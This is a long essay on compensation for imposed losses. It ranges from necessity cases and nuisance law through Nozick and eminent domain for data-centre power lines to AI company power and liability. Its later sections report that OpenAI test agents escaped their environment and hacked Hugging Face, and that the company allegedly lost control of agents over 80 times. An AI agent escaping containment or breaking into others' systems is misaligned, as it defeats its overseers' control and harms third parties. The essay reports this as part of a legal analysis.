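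In her view, whether they may go ahead depends on how much the property matters to you. If they could save the child by snapping a toothpick on your desk, it would be indecent of you to refuse, and they could ignore your refusal. If you valued the box and the drug immensely, and your reasons were not morally suspect, she thinks they would have to leave your property alone. She also considers a case where they would have to burn the last photograph of your dead mother, and acknowledges that some people would burn it.

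Thomson considers two explanations for the difference. A right may be stronger when its holder cares more about what it protects. Or the owner may have a second right, not to lose property without payment, which rescuers would violate by taking something they could not pay for. She prefers the first explanation. The second is closer to the Takings Clause, although under the clause, market value is enough even for a home its owner would never have sold.

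Thomson also disagrees with Feinberg about the amount. She thinks the rescuers owe you only part of the cost, because everyone involved should share the burden of saving the child. If the box and the drug cost $1,000 and there are four rescuers, the five of you should each bear $200, so the rescuers owe you $800. The shipping company in *Vincent* had no similar claim to share its costs, because it was saving its own ship.

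Just compensation paid out of taxes works much as Thomson suggests. The owner receives the full price of her land but, like her neighbours, pays a share of that price in tax. Thomson's suggestion therefore roughly matches the Armstrong principle.

In public emergencies, by contrast, the state often pays nothing for what it destroys. The Supreme Court of Minnesota assumed the opposite when it cited the state's duty to pay in war or other public necessity as a reason to make the shipowner pay. It distinguished cases in which the owner's property threatens others, as a burning house does. But Vicki Baker's house in McKinney threatened nobody. The police sacrificed it to protect other people, much as the crew sacrificed the dock to protect the ship. The officers did not gain from the damage as the shipowner did, but the public they protected did, and the public would be paying.

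### The neighbours of a cement plant

Harm done in an emergency ends when the danger does, but the cement plant in *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (New York Court of Appeals, 1970) harmed its neighbours every day. The plant opened near Albany in 1962, and seven landowners sued over the dirt, smoke and vibration. A trial court found that the plant was a nuisance and awarded damages for the harm so far, but refused to close it. The court put the permanent damage to the neighbours' land at $185,000. The company had invested more than $45 million in the plant and employed over 300 people there.

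New York's courts had previously stopped any nuisance that did substantial and continuing damage. *Judicially Licensed Pollution* (1970), a law review comment on the case, cites an 1876 decision against a brick kiln whose gases were killing a neighbour's ornamental trees. A court later stopped a pulp mill worth more than $1 million from polluting a stream, although the farmer who complained was losing only about $100 a year.

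The Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, abandoned that rule. It ordered an injunction against the cement plant that would end once the company paid permanent damages. The trial court could reconsider the figure of $185,000. In return for paying, the company would get a servitude, a lasting right to burden the neighbours' land, so neither they nor later owners could sue over the same harm. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, a property rule had protected the neighbours, and now only a liability rule did.

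The majority considered giving the company 18 months to stop the dust. It rejected this because cleaner methods would depend on research by the whole cement industry, which one company could not speed up. It also thought the threat of closure would pressure the company to settle. Neighbours who stood to lose $185,000 could have demanded millions to let a $45 million plant stay open.

Judge Jasen dissented. He thought the majority was "licensing a continuing wrong", because the company could go on harming its neighbours as long as it paid a fee. He also warned that the company would have no reason to reduce the dust once it had paid. The majority, however, expected the risk of paying damages to encourage research.

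Suppose a filter would cost $50,000 and prevent $100,000 of future damage to the neighbours. A company that pays for each year's harm would install it, but one that has already paid $185,000 for a permanent right to pollute would save nothing by doing so. Jasen was therefore right about this plant, and the majority's argument works only for plants that have not yet paid. Yearly damages would have preserved the incentive to reduce pollution, but they would have required repeated lawsuits.

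Jasen also compared the decision to inverse condemnation, which he argued only a project serving the public could justify. The company was polluting for its own profit. In a later New York decision, *Tom Sawyer Motor Inns, Inc. v. County of Chemung*, the court called his comparison a metaphor at best and treated *Boomer* as an ordinary nuisance case. The court was right about the legal classification. But the neighbours lost the power to refuse, as the owner of a condemned house does, and the company did not have to show any public use.

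The company in Albany did not face an emergency like a storm either. Jasen noted that it knew about its neighbours when it started production. Before building the plant, it could have bought their consent or chosen another site. The neighbours could not have demanded much more than their losses then, because the company could still have walked away. They could hold out for far more only after it had spent $45 million. If a court solves this problem by setting the price itself, the next company has a reason to build before it negotiates.

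### Nozick and the fear of a paid injury

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) pictures each person's rights as a boundary around her. He asks the general question behind these cases, which is why others should not be free to cross that boundary as long as they pay full compensation. He defines full compensation as enough to leave her no worse off, in her own view, than if nobody had crossed it.

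One problem is that people may cross a boundary in secret and never pay. If someone gains $1,000 from each crossing and is caught only a quarter of the time, he would have to end up more than $3,000 worse off each time he is caught before crossing stopped being worthwhile. A government can't hide that it has condemned a house, but it may avoid paying for flooding a farm if the farmer can't afford to sue. Even when Nozick assumes that compensation is easy to collect, he still finds reasons to forbid some crossings.

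Nozick's most original reason for why we punish assault instead of putting a price on it is fear. Someone who hears that a man slipped, broke his arm and collected $2,000 may think the man was lucky. But if a stranger says he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will spend the month afraid. A larger payment doesn't remove the fear, and people he threatens but never injures are paid nothing for theirs. Nozick says he would not be nervous if someone might take his car next month and compensate him for it.

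A house falls somewhere between the broken arm and the car. An investor who owns a rented building may not mind losing it at a fair price. A widow who has lived in her home for forty years may dread a letter from the highway department, and so may neighbours whose houses the road eventually misses. Legal procedure reduces this fear, because a state that has to make an offer and go to court cannot take anyone by surprise. Police raids are closer to the broken arm, since a city that fired tear gas into randomly chosen homes could not justify it by promising to repair them.

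Nozick admits that people who grew up among such acts might learn to tolerate the risk. If so, fear would not be a very deep reason for forbidding the acts.

### Who keeps the gain from a forced sale?

Nozick's second reason is that full compensation gives the whole gain to the person who crosses the boundary, whereas a voluntary buyer usually has to share it with the seller. For example, the woman whose house has a market value of $200,000 would not sell it for less than $260,000. If the road that would use her land is worth $300,000 to taxpayers before they pay for the house, paying her $260,000 leaves them with the whole $40,000 gain.

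| What she receives | Her gain | Taxpayers' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fair market value, $200,000 | −$60,000 | +$100,000 |
| Full compensation in Nozick's sense, $260,000 | $0 | +$40,000 |
| A price agreed halfway, $280,000 | +$20,000 | +$20,000 |

Nozick calls the price the two sides would have negotiated "market compensation". It differs from fair market value, which leaves the woman with less than even full compensation would. His objection is therefore stronger against actual eminent domain than against the system he imagined.

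Nozick's argument shows only that giving the whole gain to the taker is arbitrary, not that owners should receive whatever they could have bargained for. If a road needs fifty plots, the last owner to sell can demand a high price because she can block the road, but that power is little evidence of what she deserves. Nozick concedes that nobody has an acceptable theory of the fair price. Michigan's 125% rule can give the owner some of the gain, although Michigan pays the same percentage whether a project produces a large gain or none.

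On Nozick's view, Atlantic Cement should have paid its neighbours for the use of their land as a dump, and the price could have been well above $185,000. One could object that the company did not use the land to make cement and only damaged it as a side effect, but Nozick rejects this distinction because places to dump waste have a market price too.

### People who were never asked

Nozick's third reason is that a system of paid crossings uses people as means. They know that anyone who can afford the payment may upset their plans. But he doesn't think society should forbid every crossing that lacks consent, because people would then face punishment for accidents, and nobody could do something very useful if it affected someone they couldn't identify or reach in time.

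He therefore considers allowing a crossing when consent is impossible or very expensive to get for some reason other than the victim's refusal. The hiker meets this condition because she cannot reach the cabin's owner. The rescuers meet it while you are out of town, but not once you have refused on the phone.

Thomson would go further and let them ignore a refusal over something trivial. She criticises Nozick for never settling how strong rights are. In her view, his argument against redistributive taxes assumes that nothing can override a property right, and the case of the child who needs the drug shows that this assumption is false.

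Eminent domain has trouble meeting Nozick's condition, since the state usually knows who the owner is and has already asked her to sell. Its best defence is that owners may hold out for more money, and the state can't tell an owner who is bargaining from one who truly wants to stay. This defence is much weaker when a town needs one site for a clinic and could buy any of several, and it doesn't help a town like Johnston, which took land to stop its owners from building on it.

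Nozick doesn't reach a precise rule. He says that allowing boundary crossings only when their benefits are "great enough" helps little without some social mechanism for deciding when they are. He also worries that people may cross a boundary and then be unable to afford the compensation. Eminent domain deals with the risk of nonpayment fairly well where, as in Texas, the government must pay or deposit the award before it takes possession. It deals less well with deciding whether the benefits are great enough, because courts mostly let legislatures decide what counts as a public use.

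### When is it defensible to act and pay?

Payment alone does not make it permissible to impose a loss in any of these cases. The crew is allowed to damage the dock only because of the storm, and on a calm day no sum would entitle them to wreck it for convenience. Four conditions together make it defensible to act first and pay afterwards.

- **Necessity.** The act prevents a much greater loss or produces a much greater benefit, and no less harmful act would do. Without this condition, a rich man could take his neighbour's garden simply because he could afford it.
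- **Impracticable consent.** The owner is out of reach, there is no time to ask, or there are too many owners to bargain with. If one owner can easily be asked and says no, Thomson's toothpick shows that her refusal need not be final, but overriding it requires a far stronger reason than saving money.
- **A loss that money can repair.** In Goodin's terms, the payment should let the owner pursue the same ends as before. It can replace a dock or a window, but not the photograph.
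- **A judge other than the taker.** People who want something tend to exaggerate their need for it and underestimate what it costs others. In an emergency, a court can only review the decision afterwards. When there is time, someone independent should decide beforehand whether the taking is necessary, as well as what it costs.

The table applies these conditions to the main cases.

| Case | Was it necessary? | Was consent impracticable? | Can money repair the loss? | Who judges? |
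|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship at the dock | Yes | Yes, there was no time to bargain | Yes | A court, afterwards |
| Hiker in the cabin | Yes | Yes, the owner was away | Yes, unless she burns something irreplaceable | A court, if the hiker doesn't pay willingly |
| Cement plant | Not when the company chose the site | No, it could have asked before building | Damage to land, but not to health | A court, once the plant was running |
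| Road across fifty plots | Only if no better route exists | Often, because owners can hold out | For an investor, but less so for someone attached to her home | Courts on the price, but mostly the state on the need |

Imposing a loss and paying for it is easier to justify for the road than for the cement plant, but harder than for the ship. The justification for the road is weakest on who judges whether it is necessary, because the commissioners who value a house in Texas cannot consider that question.

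A court applying these conditions in *Boomer* would not have had to close a plant with 300 workers. It could have made the company pay each year for that year's damage, plus an amount reflecting the price the neighbours might have negotiated before 1962.

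## What do private companies owe when they hold state-like power?

Atlantic Cement had to pay its neighbours because its plant was a nuisance. The Takings Clause did not apply, since it binds governments. A private company that damages someone's land is usually liable only under tort law or a contract. The clause does apply when a company uses public authority, as railways, pipeline companies and utilities do when a legislature lets them condemn land. Georgia's largest power company had that authority when it was buying land in 2026, partly to supply electricity to AI data centres. Some scholars think AI companies themselves now govern people, although no legislature has given them the power to do so.

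### Why the Constitution rarely binds companies

Lawyers call this limit the state-action doctrine. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co.* (1974), a Pennsylvania power company cut off Catherine Jackson's electricity over unpaid bills. She argued that a closely regulated company with a monopoly had to give her notice and a hearing first, as a government would. The Supreme Court rejected her claim 6–3, because the state had not ordered the disconnection and supplying electricity was not traditionally a job for governments alone. Justice Rehnquist added that the case would have been quite different if the company had been using a sovereign power such as eminent domain.

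The US Supreme Court has occasionally treated a company as a government because the company did a government's job. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), a shipbuilding company owned a town near Mobile, including its streets and pavements. Police arrested Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, for handing out religious literature there. The Court held that the Constitution protected her because the town worked like any other. It has kept this exception narrow, and in 2019 it refused by five votes to four to apply constitutional free-speech rules to a private non-profit that ran Manhattan's public-access television channels.

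Whether an act counts as a taking depends on whose authority makes the owner submit to it. A private cable company owned the wire on Jean Loretto's roof, but the wire was a taking because New York law stopped her from refusing it. A company with the power to condemn can get a homeowner's house by paying its market value, while an ordinary developer needs her consent. She therefore has stronger protection against the developer, even though only the company with condemnation power has a constitutional duty to pay her.

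### Railways, mills and mines

*The Meaning of “Taken for Public Use”* (Merrill, 2025) describes how companies get the power of eminent domain. The power belongs to the legislature, which must expressly delegate it before a town, utility or common carrier (a business that transports goods or people for the public) can condemn property. A company that uses this power must pay just compensation, as a government would. The pipeline company in North Dakota accepts this duty, and the Supreme Court dispute is only about whether it must also pay the ranchers' legal costs.

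Nineteenth-century legislatures freely gave private parties the power to take or use other people's land. In *Head v. Amoskeag Manufacturing Co.* (1885), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let a mill owner build a dam and flood a neighbour's farmland, as long as he paid 50% more than the land was worth. In 1905 the Court let a Utah farmer widen an irrigation ditch across someone else's land. The next year it let a mining company run an aerial line over private land to carry ore to a railway station two miles away.

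Epstein's *Kelo at the Crossroads of Constitutional and Administrative Law* explains these cases as responses to holdouts. A mine has to be where the ore is, so a neighbour who controls the only way out can demand most of its profit. Nevada's supreme court used similar reasoning in 1876 to distinguish railways, which have to follow the most feasible and direct route, from hotels, which can usually be built on another site.

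### Susette Kelo's house

The city of New London, Connecticut, wanted to redevelop the neighbourhood around a new Pfizer plant. It let a private non-profit corporation condemn homes there in the city's name. Susette Kelo refused to sell her house, which nobody claimed was run down.

In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the homeowner, Susette Kelo. Justice Stevens wrote that economic development is a public purpose and that courts should defer to a city with a carefully considered plan. Justice O'Connor dissented, objecting that almost any home could now be taken for a business that would pay more tax. The redevelopment was never built. Epstein reports that the site of Kelo's house became a rubbish dump, and Pfizer eventually left the city.

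*Kelo* was very unpopular. Forty-five states passed laws to reform eminent domain, according to *Power companies are using eminent domain to seize land for data centers* (Walayat, 2026). Somin has argued that many of these laws achieve little, because they still let cities condemn "blighted" areas, which they define very broadly. State constitutions can be stricter. The supreme courts of Michigan, Ohio and Oklahoma forbid governments to take land from one private owner and transfer it to another purely for economic development. Michigan's court reached that position a year before *Kelo*, when it overruled its own decision allowing Detroit to clear Poletown for General Motors.

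### Two readings of "public use"

Merrill thinks judges should not strike down a taking for having too private a purpose. He reads "taken for public use" as describing which takings require payment. On this view, compensation is due when the government or its delegate forces someone to hand over a particular asset as an input to a publicly authorised project. This explains why the government had to pay for steamboats it seized to carry goods for the Union army, but not for the oil terminals near Manila that it destroyed only to keep them from the enemy.

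The text partly supports him, since the clause does not explicitly ban taking property for private use. Early American governments also let people condemn land for mills, private roads and the drainage of private fields. His reading still protects owners, because the legislature must clearly authorise a taking and the owner must be paid. He trusts voters to add further limits and cites the reaction to *Kelo* as evidence that they will.

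Epstein would allow a taking only if the public will use the property or if physical conditions create a serious holdout problem. The taking in *Kelo* fails both tests in his view, because private developers were to get the land and the city did not need Kelo's plot to complete the project. He also draws on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court stopped deferring to federal agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. He sees no good reason for courts to keep deferring to cities about what counts as a public use.

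His best argument is that the usual award falls short of many owners' losses, so an owner can lose heavily to benefit somebody else's business. If compensation left owners no worse off, it would matter much less who received the land.

He also criticises *Brinkmann v. Town of Southold* (2024), in which a New York town condemned a family's land for a park after the family had tried for years to build a hardware store there. A federal appeals court upheld the taking 2–1 and refused to ask whether the park was a pretext for stopping the store. Epstein points out that many of the shoppers, suppliers and workers who would have benefited from the store could not vote in the town. Merrill's confidence in voters therefore applies better to homeowners like Kelo than to the Brinkmanns.

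### A power line through four counties

Georgia Power plans to build a 35-mile, 500-kilovolt transmission line between a substation in Fayette County, south of Atlanta, and its Wansley power station. Georgia Power's *Ashley Park* project page gives mid-2028 as the completion date. The company needs more than 300 parcels of land and estimates that 70–80% of the line's power will help serve data centres, according to CBS News' *Georgia family says they're forced to sell home*. The rest would meet growing demand from homes and other businesses.

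Hong (2026), in *'My childhood home is being taken'*, attributes about 330 parcels to the company's entire plan for more than 1,000 miles of lines. That would be only one parcel every three miles, so the CBS News account is more plausible. A company representative could not confirm the 70–80% estimate to Hong, but in a 2025 agreement the company and its state regulator expected data centres to use about 80% of nearly 10,000 megawatts of new generation.

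Georgia Power denies that it is building the line for a specific customer or facility. This can be true even if data centres use most of the power, because several companies are building them nearby. A data centre campus in Fayetteville, where Microsoft leases the first building, is already a Georgia Power customer, according to AJC's *The data center boom is transforming Georgia* (2026).

Ansley Brown told WSB-TV that the company's first letter "made us overnight lawyers". Her mother sold the family home to the company, which could have tried to condemn it if she had refused. Brown called this theft and told CBS News that her mother wanted an apology.

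Other owners will keep their houses but lose some of the land around them. Rachael Maszk and her husband own two acres, and the company wants an easement over about a third of it, including the woods behind their porch. She would rather the company buy the whole property. The Macon Melody's *Georgia Power has a massive plan for new power lines* describes a couple who will lose the woods between their pool and an existing line. A lawyer who represents landowners told Hong that such easements can forbid permanent buildings and let the utility add more equipment later.

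### What does "less than 1%" measure?

Georgia Power describes condemnation as a last resort that it uses in under 1% of its land deals. It told Hong it had condemned land only five times in the past year, and never a home. It said its offers in such cases start at 125% of the appraised value, the same percentage that Michigan requires when a government condemns someone's main home.

These figures show that few owners end up in court, but not how many sold willingly, because every owner knows the company can go to court to take her property if she refuses. The woman in the earlier example had a house that would sell for $200,000, but she would not part with it for less than $260,000. If the company offers her $250,000 and a court would probably award $200,000, she will accept, even though she ends up $10,000 worse off by her own valuation. The company would count her among the more than 99%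 who reached an agreement.

Owners facing the threat of condemnation still have some bargaining power, because lawsuits cost the company time and money. John Zola owns 40 acres in Pennsylvania, where a utility wants to build a line past his family's homes. Levy (2026) reports in *It's not just data centers* that the utility's offer to him rose from $17,000 to $85,000, while landowners there feared condemnation if they refused. Zola said no amount would be enough.

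### Is a line for data centres a public use?

Courts normally let utilities condemn land for power lines. In a 1916 case quoted by Epstein, the Supreme Court said that if supplying power to the public is not a public purpose, "we should be at a loss to say what is."

State courts have ruled differently on particular power lines. According to Walayat, the supreme courts of South Dakota and Vermont upheld condemnations because the lines would bring at least some energy and a more reliable grid to customers in the state. Mississippi's supreme court refused a condemnation in 1984 because the line would have carried power into Louisiana without helping anyone in Mississippi. Texas requires a common carrier's project to serve the public and not only the company that builds it.

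These rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the courts in South Dakota, Vermont and Mississippi all looked for a benefit to people in the state. Georgia Power's line would probably pass that test, because even a fifth of its power would serve many homes and businesses. Walayat expects courts to accept reliability as a public use, though owners may still be able to argue that a particular line does little for local customers.

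Merrill and Epstein would probably both allow this line too. It is part of a project that public authority has approved, and it has to cross hundreds of properties whose owners could each block it. Epstein's reading would make more difference if a line served a single data centre. A mine has to be where the ore is, but a data centre, like the hotel in the Nevada case, can more easily be built elsewhere. The developer of another large campus in the area told AJC that it had chosen a site beside a power station to avoid the need for new lines across the county. The case for forcing homeowners to sell is weaker when a company can avoid the need for a line by choosing a different site.

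### Who pays for the line and who gains?

The data centre companies gain a power supply without negotiating with any homeowners. The utility gains too, because regulators normally let it earn a return on what it builds. Other customers may get a more reliable grid and lower bills. Georgia Power told Hong that large users will pay more, which the company forecasts will save each household about $102 a year from 2029.

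Taxpayers contribute as well. Georgia waives sales tax on equipment for data centres that invest enough, and a University of Georgia evaluation cited by Hong projected that the exemption would leave the state about $574 million worse off. Lawmakers voted in 2024 to suspend new exemptions, but the governor vetoed the bill.

The owners along the route bear the losses that market value leaves out. Under the Armstrong principle, the people who benefit should cover these losses, which would cost them very little. If Georgia Power paid 300 owners an extra $50,000 each, it would spend $15 million, or less than $6 for each of its 2.7 million customers. That one-time charge equals about three weeks of the savings the company promises each household. The company could also charge the whole amount to data centres, so that households would pay nothing.

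A regulator could require such payments without deciding whether AI is worth the land it uses. It could also make the company report how many owners sold after the company mentioned condemnation, which would be a better measure of consent than the number of lawsuits.

### When does a company govern people?

A statute gives Georgia Power its authority over landowners. Companies without statutory authority can still have great power over people, and scholars have proposed several signs that this power resembles a state's.

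One state-like power is making rules that people cannot refuse. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2026) discusses the 79-page "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic published for its model Claude. The document ranks Anthropic's instructions above those of businesses that use the model, and the businesses' instructions above those of ordinary users. Abiri considers it serious and unusually open, but he argues that publishing rules does not make the people who write them accountable to the people affected. He describes a 2023 experiment in which about a thousand Americans helped write principles for an AI model. Those principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by only about half, and Abiri notes that the later constitution doesn't mention the experiment.

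Another sign of state-like power is that people cannot leave. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, Stanger (2026) argues that people who depend on AI companies have "no exit and no voice". The same company trains the model, owns the computers it runs on and can change the rules at any time. A user who switches to a rival cannot take the months of conversations and corrections that made the system useful to her. Stanger compares these companies to the East India Company, a private firm that collected taxes, raised armies and administered justice for millions of people in the eighteenth century.

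Control of essential services is a third form of state-like power. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) cites the view that a state's capacity depends on how well it delivers important public goods, such as security, health care and education. A company that controls such a service can do great harm by withdrawing it, as Jackson's utility did when it cut off her electricity.

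American constitutional law gives these signs little weight unless a company also has public authority or does a government's traditional job.

| What the company does | Can people refuse or leave? | Does it act for the state? | Do constitutional duties apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A utility condemns land | No | Yes, under a power the legislature gave it | Yes, it must pay just compensation |
| A utility cuts off a customer | Hardly, if it is the only supplier | No, according to *Jackson* | No |
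| A company runs a whole town | Only by moving away | In effect, because it does a government's job | Yes, at least for free speech |
| An AI company changes its rules | Yes, but they lose their history with the service | No | No |

### Companies without police

The main objection to calling AI companies state-like is that they cannot force anyone to obey. Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of force, and an AI company has no police, prisons or power to tax. A person who stops using its service breaks no law. Stanger's claim that users have no exit is too strong, since they can choose between several competing companies or run smaller models on their own computers. They may lose something valuable by switching, but they have an option that Ansley Brown's mother lacked, because changing power companies would not have let her keep her home.

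Governments also have ways to control these companies. Singh and Reuel list antitrust suits, fines, export controls and limits on access to electricity and computing power. They cite *Leviathan vs Goliath*, a paper that concludes big technology companies are unlikely to replace states, although their wealth may let them capture or ignore the governments meant to regulate them.

A dispute in 2026 gives some support to both sides, because the government could punish an AI company but could not easily do without it. The US Defense Department demanded unrestricted use of Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never given an American company, and Anthropic sued. Abiri cites reports that the armed forces still used Claude during strikes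 on Iran in March because it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove quickly.

Singh and Reuel also criticise the assumption that states and AI companies are always rivals, because states often strengthen these companies. Georgia has done so through its tax exemption and the condemnation power it gave Georgia Power, the utility. AI companies there benefit from eminent domain without holding the power themselves, so the constitutional duty to pay falls on Georgia Power.

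### Would the same duty help?

Even if a court treated an AI company as a government, the Takings Clause would give most people little compensation. A translator might earn $60,000 a year from a service she has built on a company's model, and lose that income when the company changes its terms. If a government ended her business by regulation, an American court would probably award her nothing, although a French court might compensate her under *La Fleurette*. Making AI companies pay for losses like hers would therefore require a broader duty than American governments have.

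Abiri and Stanger do not ask for compensation either. Abiri wants democratic institutions to decide the principles that govern AI systems. Stanger wants users to be able to take their history to another provider, as they can keep a phone number when they change networks. Her proposal suits the problem of exit well because it would make leaving easier. A company that treated users badly would then lose them, and they would have less reason to ask a court what it owed them.

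It would not help people who never chose the service. If an employer's AI system rejects an applicant's CV, the applicant has no account to move and may not know which company built the system.

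## What can people harmed by AI recover today?

In the United States, a job applicant rejected by an employer's AI system can sue if the system illegally discriminated against her. A federal court in California has let one applicant sue Workday, which supplied the software, on the theory that the company acted as the employer's agent, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). An applicant whom the system only ranked below better candidates has no claim, even if she badly needed the job.

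Other losses from AI divide in much the same way. By December 2026, companies hacked by AI agents had several possible claims, and authors whose books an AI company had pirated had won a large settlement. Workers and businesses that lost income because AI did their work more cheaply usually had no claim. Almost everyone who could recover had to show that someone had acted wrongfully, whereas the Takings Clause makes governments pay for lawful acts.

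### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that the agents were its own, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

Hugging Face chose not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what the agents had done and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for developers and researchers to build security tools. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request by late July. Delangue did not present the $100 million as an estimate of his company's losses, and the whole field would have shared the benefit.

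The first lawsuit came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that, as far as it knew, had not been hacked by an AI agent. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Its founder decided somebody should sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST wants an injunction to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without permission.

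A new California law helps LASST. Since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. But LASST still has to show that it may sue under the state's unfair competition law, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property themselves. California's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter a threat to its existing mission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

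Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court for an injunction against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. It would bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, according to the National Law Review.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, a harm to a whole community. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

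Bonta argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This argument resembles the Armstrong principle, except that Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking the law.

California wants an injunction, civil penalties, the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. The two named defendants would owe $400,000 if 80 incidents each counted once against both, and $88 million if each of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack counted separately.

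In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman replied that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident.

None of these efforts would clearly repay Hugging Face for its losses.

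| Who is asking | What they want from OpenAI | Money for Hugging Face's losses? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's chief executive | Records of the attack and $100 million of computing power for security research | No, the computing power would be for the whole field |
| LASST | An injunction | No |
| Florida | An injunction | No, not from the orders it requests |
| California | An injunction, penalties, and the return of money or profits | Probably not |

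The penalties would go to public funds. Returning money would mainly help people who had paid OpenAI because of misleading claims, and Hugging Face's losses were of a different kind. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) observes that the hacked company pays for the cleanup. California's approach resembles one that Heller and Krier recommend for some takings, in which whoever caused the loss pays but the victim does not necessarily receive the money.

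### Could a hacked company recover its losses?

Hugging Face would have had a stronger claim to damages than anyone who has sued. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim who has lost at least $5,000 sue the hacker, and California's computer crime law lets the owner of a hacked computer recover compensatory damages.

Dickinson Wright points out that hacking laws generally require intent or knowledge, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agents were doing. California's ban on blaming the AI does not obviously solve this problem, because a company could deny having the required knowledge without blaming its agents. A victim could instead sue for negligence, but American courts often reject such claims when the losses are purely financial, such as the cost of investigating a break-in.

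Businesses that use AI agents may also have to pay for harm the agents cause. One large provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Those terms do not bind other people the agent harms, but a business that has to compensate them may be unable to recover the money from the provider.

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill to close some of these gaps. It would apply the federal hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would be civilly and criminally liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop them.

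MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley summed up his approach as "if you break it, you pay for it". The bill is narrower, because a developer that had taken reasonable precautions would not have to pay, even if its agents shut down a hospital.

The bill was still a proposal in mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI.

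### Should careful developers pay too?

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should hold developers of the most advanced AI systems strictly liable, which means they would have to pay for injuries their systems cause, however careful they were. This rule already applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting rock with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil thinks developing these AI systems should count as one, because developers do not fully understand them and even the best precautions known may not make them safe.

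He thinks negligence law is too narrow. If a man driving a large car hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether he was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court would ask whether an AI company had run the usual safety tests, but probably not whether it should have released the system at all.

Suppose a company wants to run an experiment with a new agent. Even with every standard precaution, there is a 10% chance that the agent will escape and do $50 million of damage, so the expected damage is $5 million. The table shows whether a company that cares only about profit would go ahead.

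| Value to the company | Value to other people | Is the experiment worth the risk? | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3m | $0 | No | Goes ahead | Stops |
| $8m | $0 | Yes | Goes ahead | Goes ahead, and pays for any damage |
| $3m | $4m | Yes | Goes ahead | Stops |

Strict liability improves the decision in the first row and leaves it unchanged in the second, where it also compensates the victims. The last row shows the main objection, that strict liability could stop useful work. Weil replies that if the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm and continue at roughly the same pace. This works only if they receive most of the benefits. A company that discovers a cheap treatment for a disease may earn far less than the treatment is worth to patients, yet it would bear the full cost of an accident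 along the way. Weil recognises this problem for safety research, which also helps rival companies, and suggests supporting that research with prizes and subsidies.

Some critics object even to liability based on fault. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. Hawley's office says in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* that the bill would let people sue over AI systems as they can over other dangerous products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warns that this bill and another from Hawley would set back American AI and the economy.

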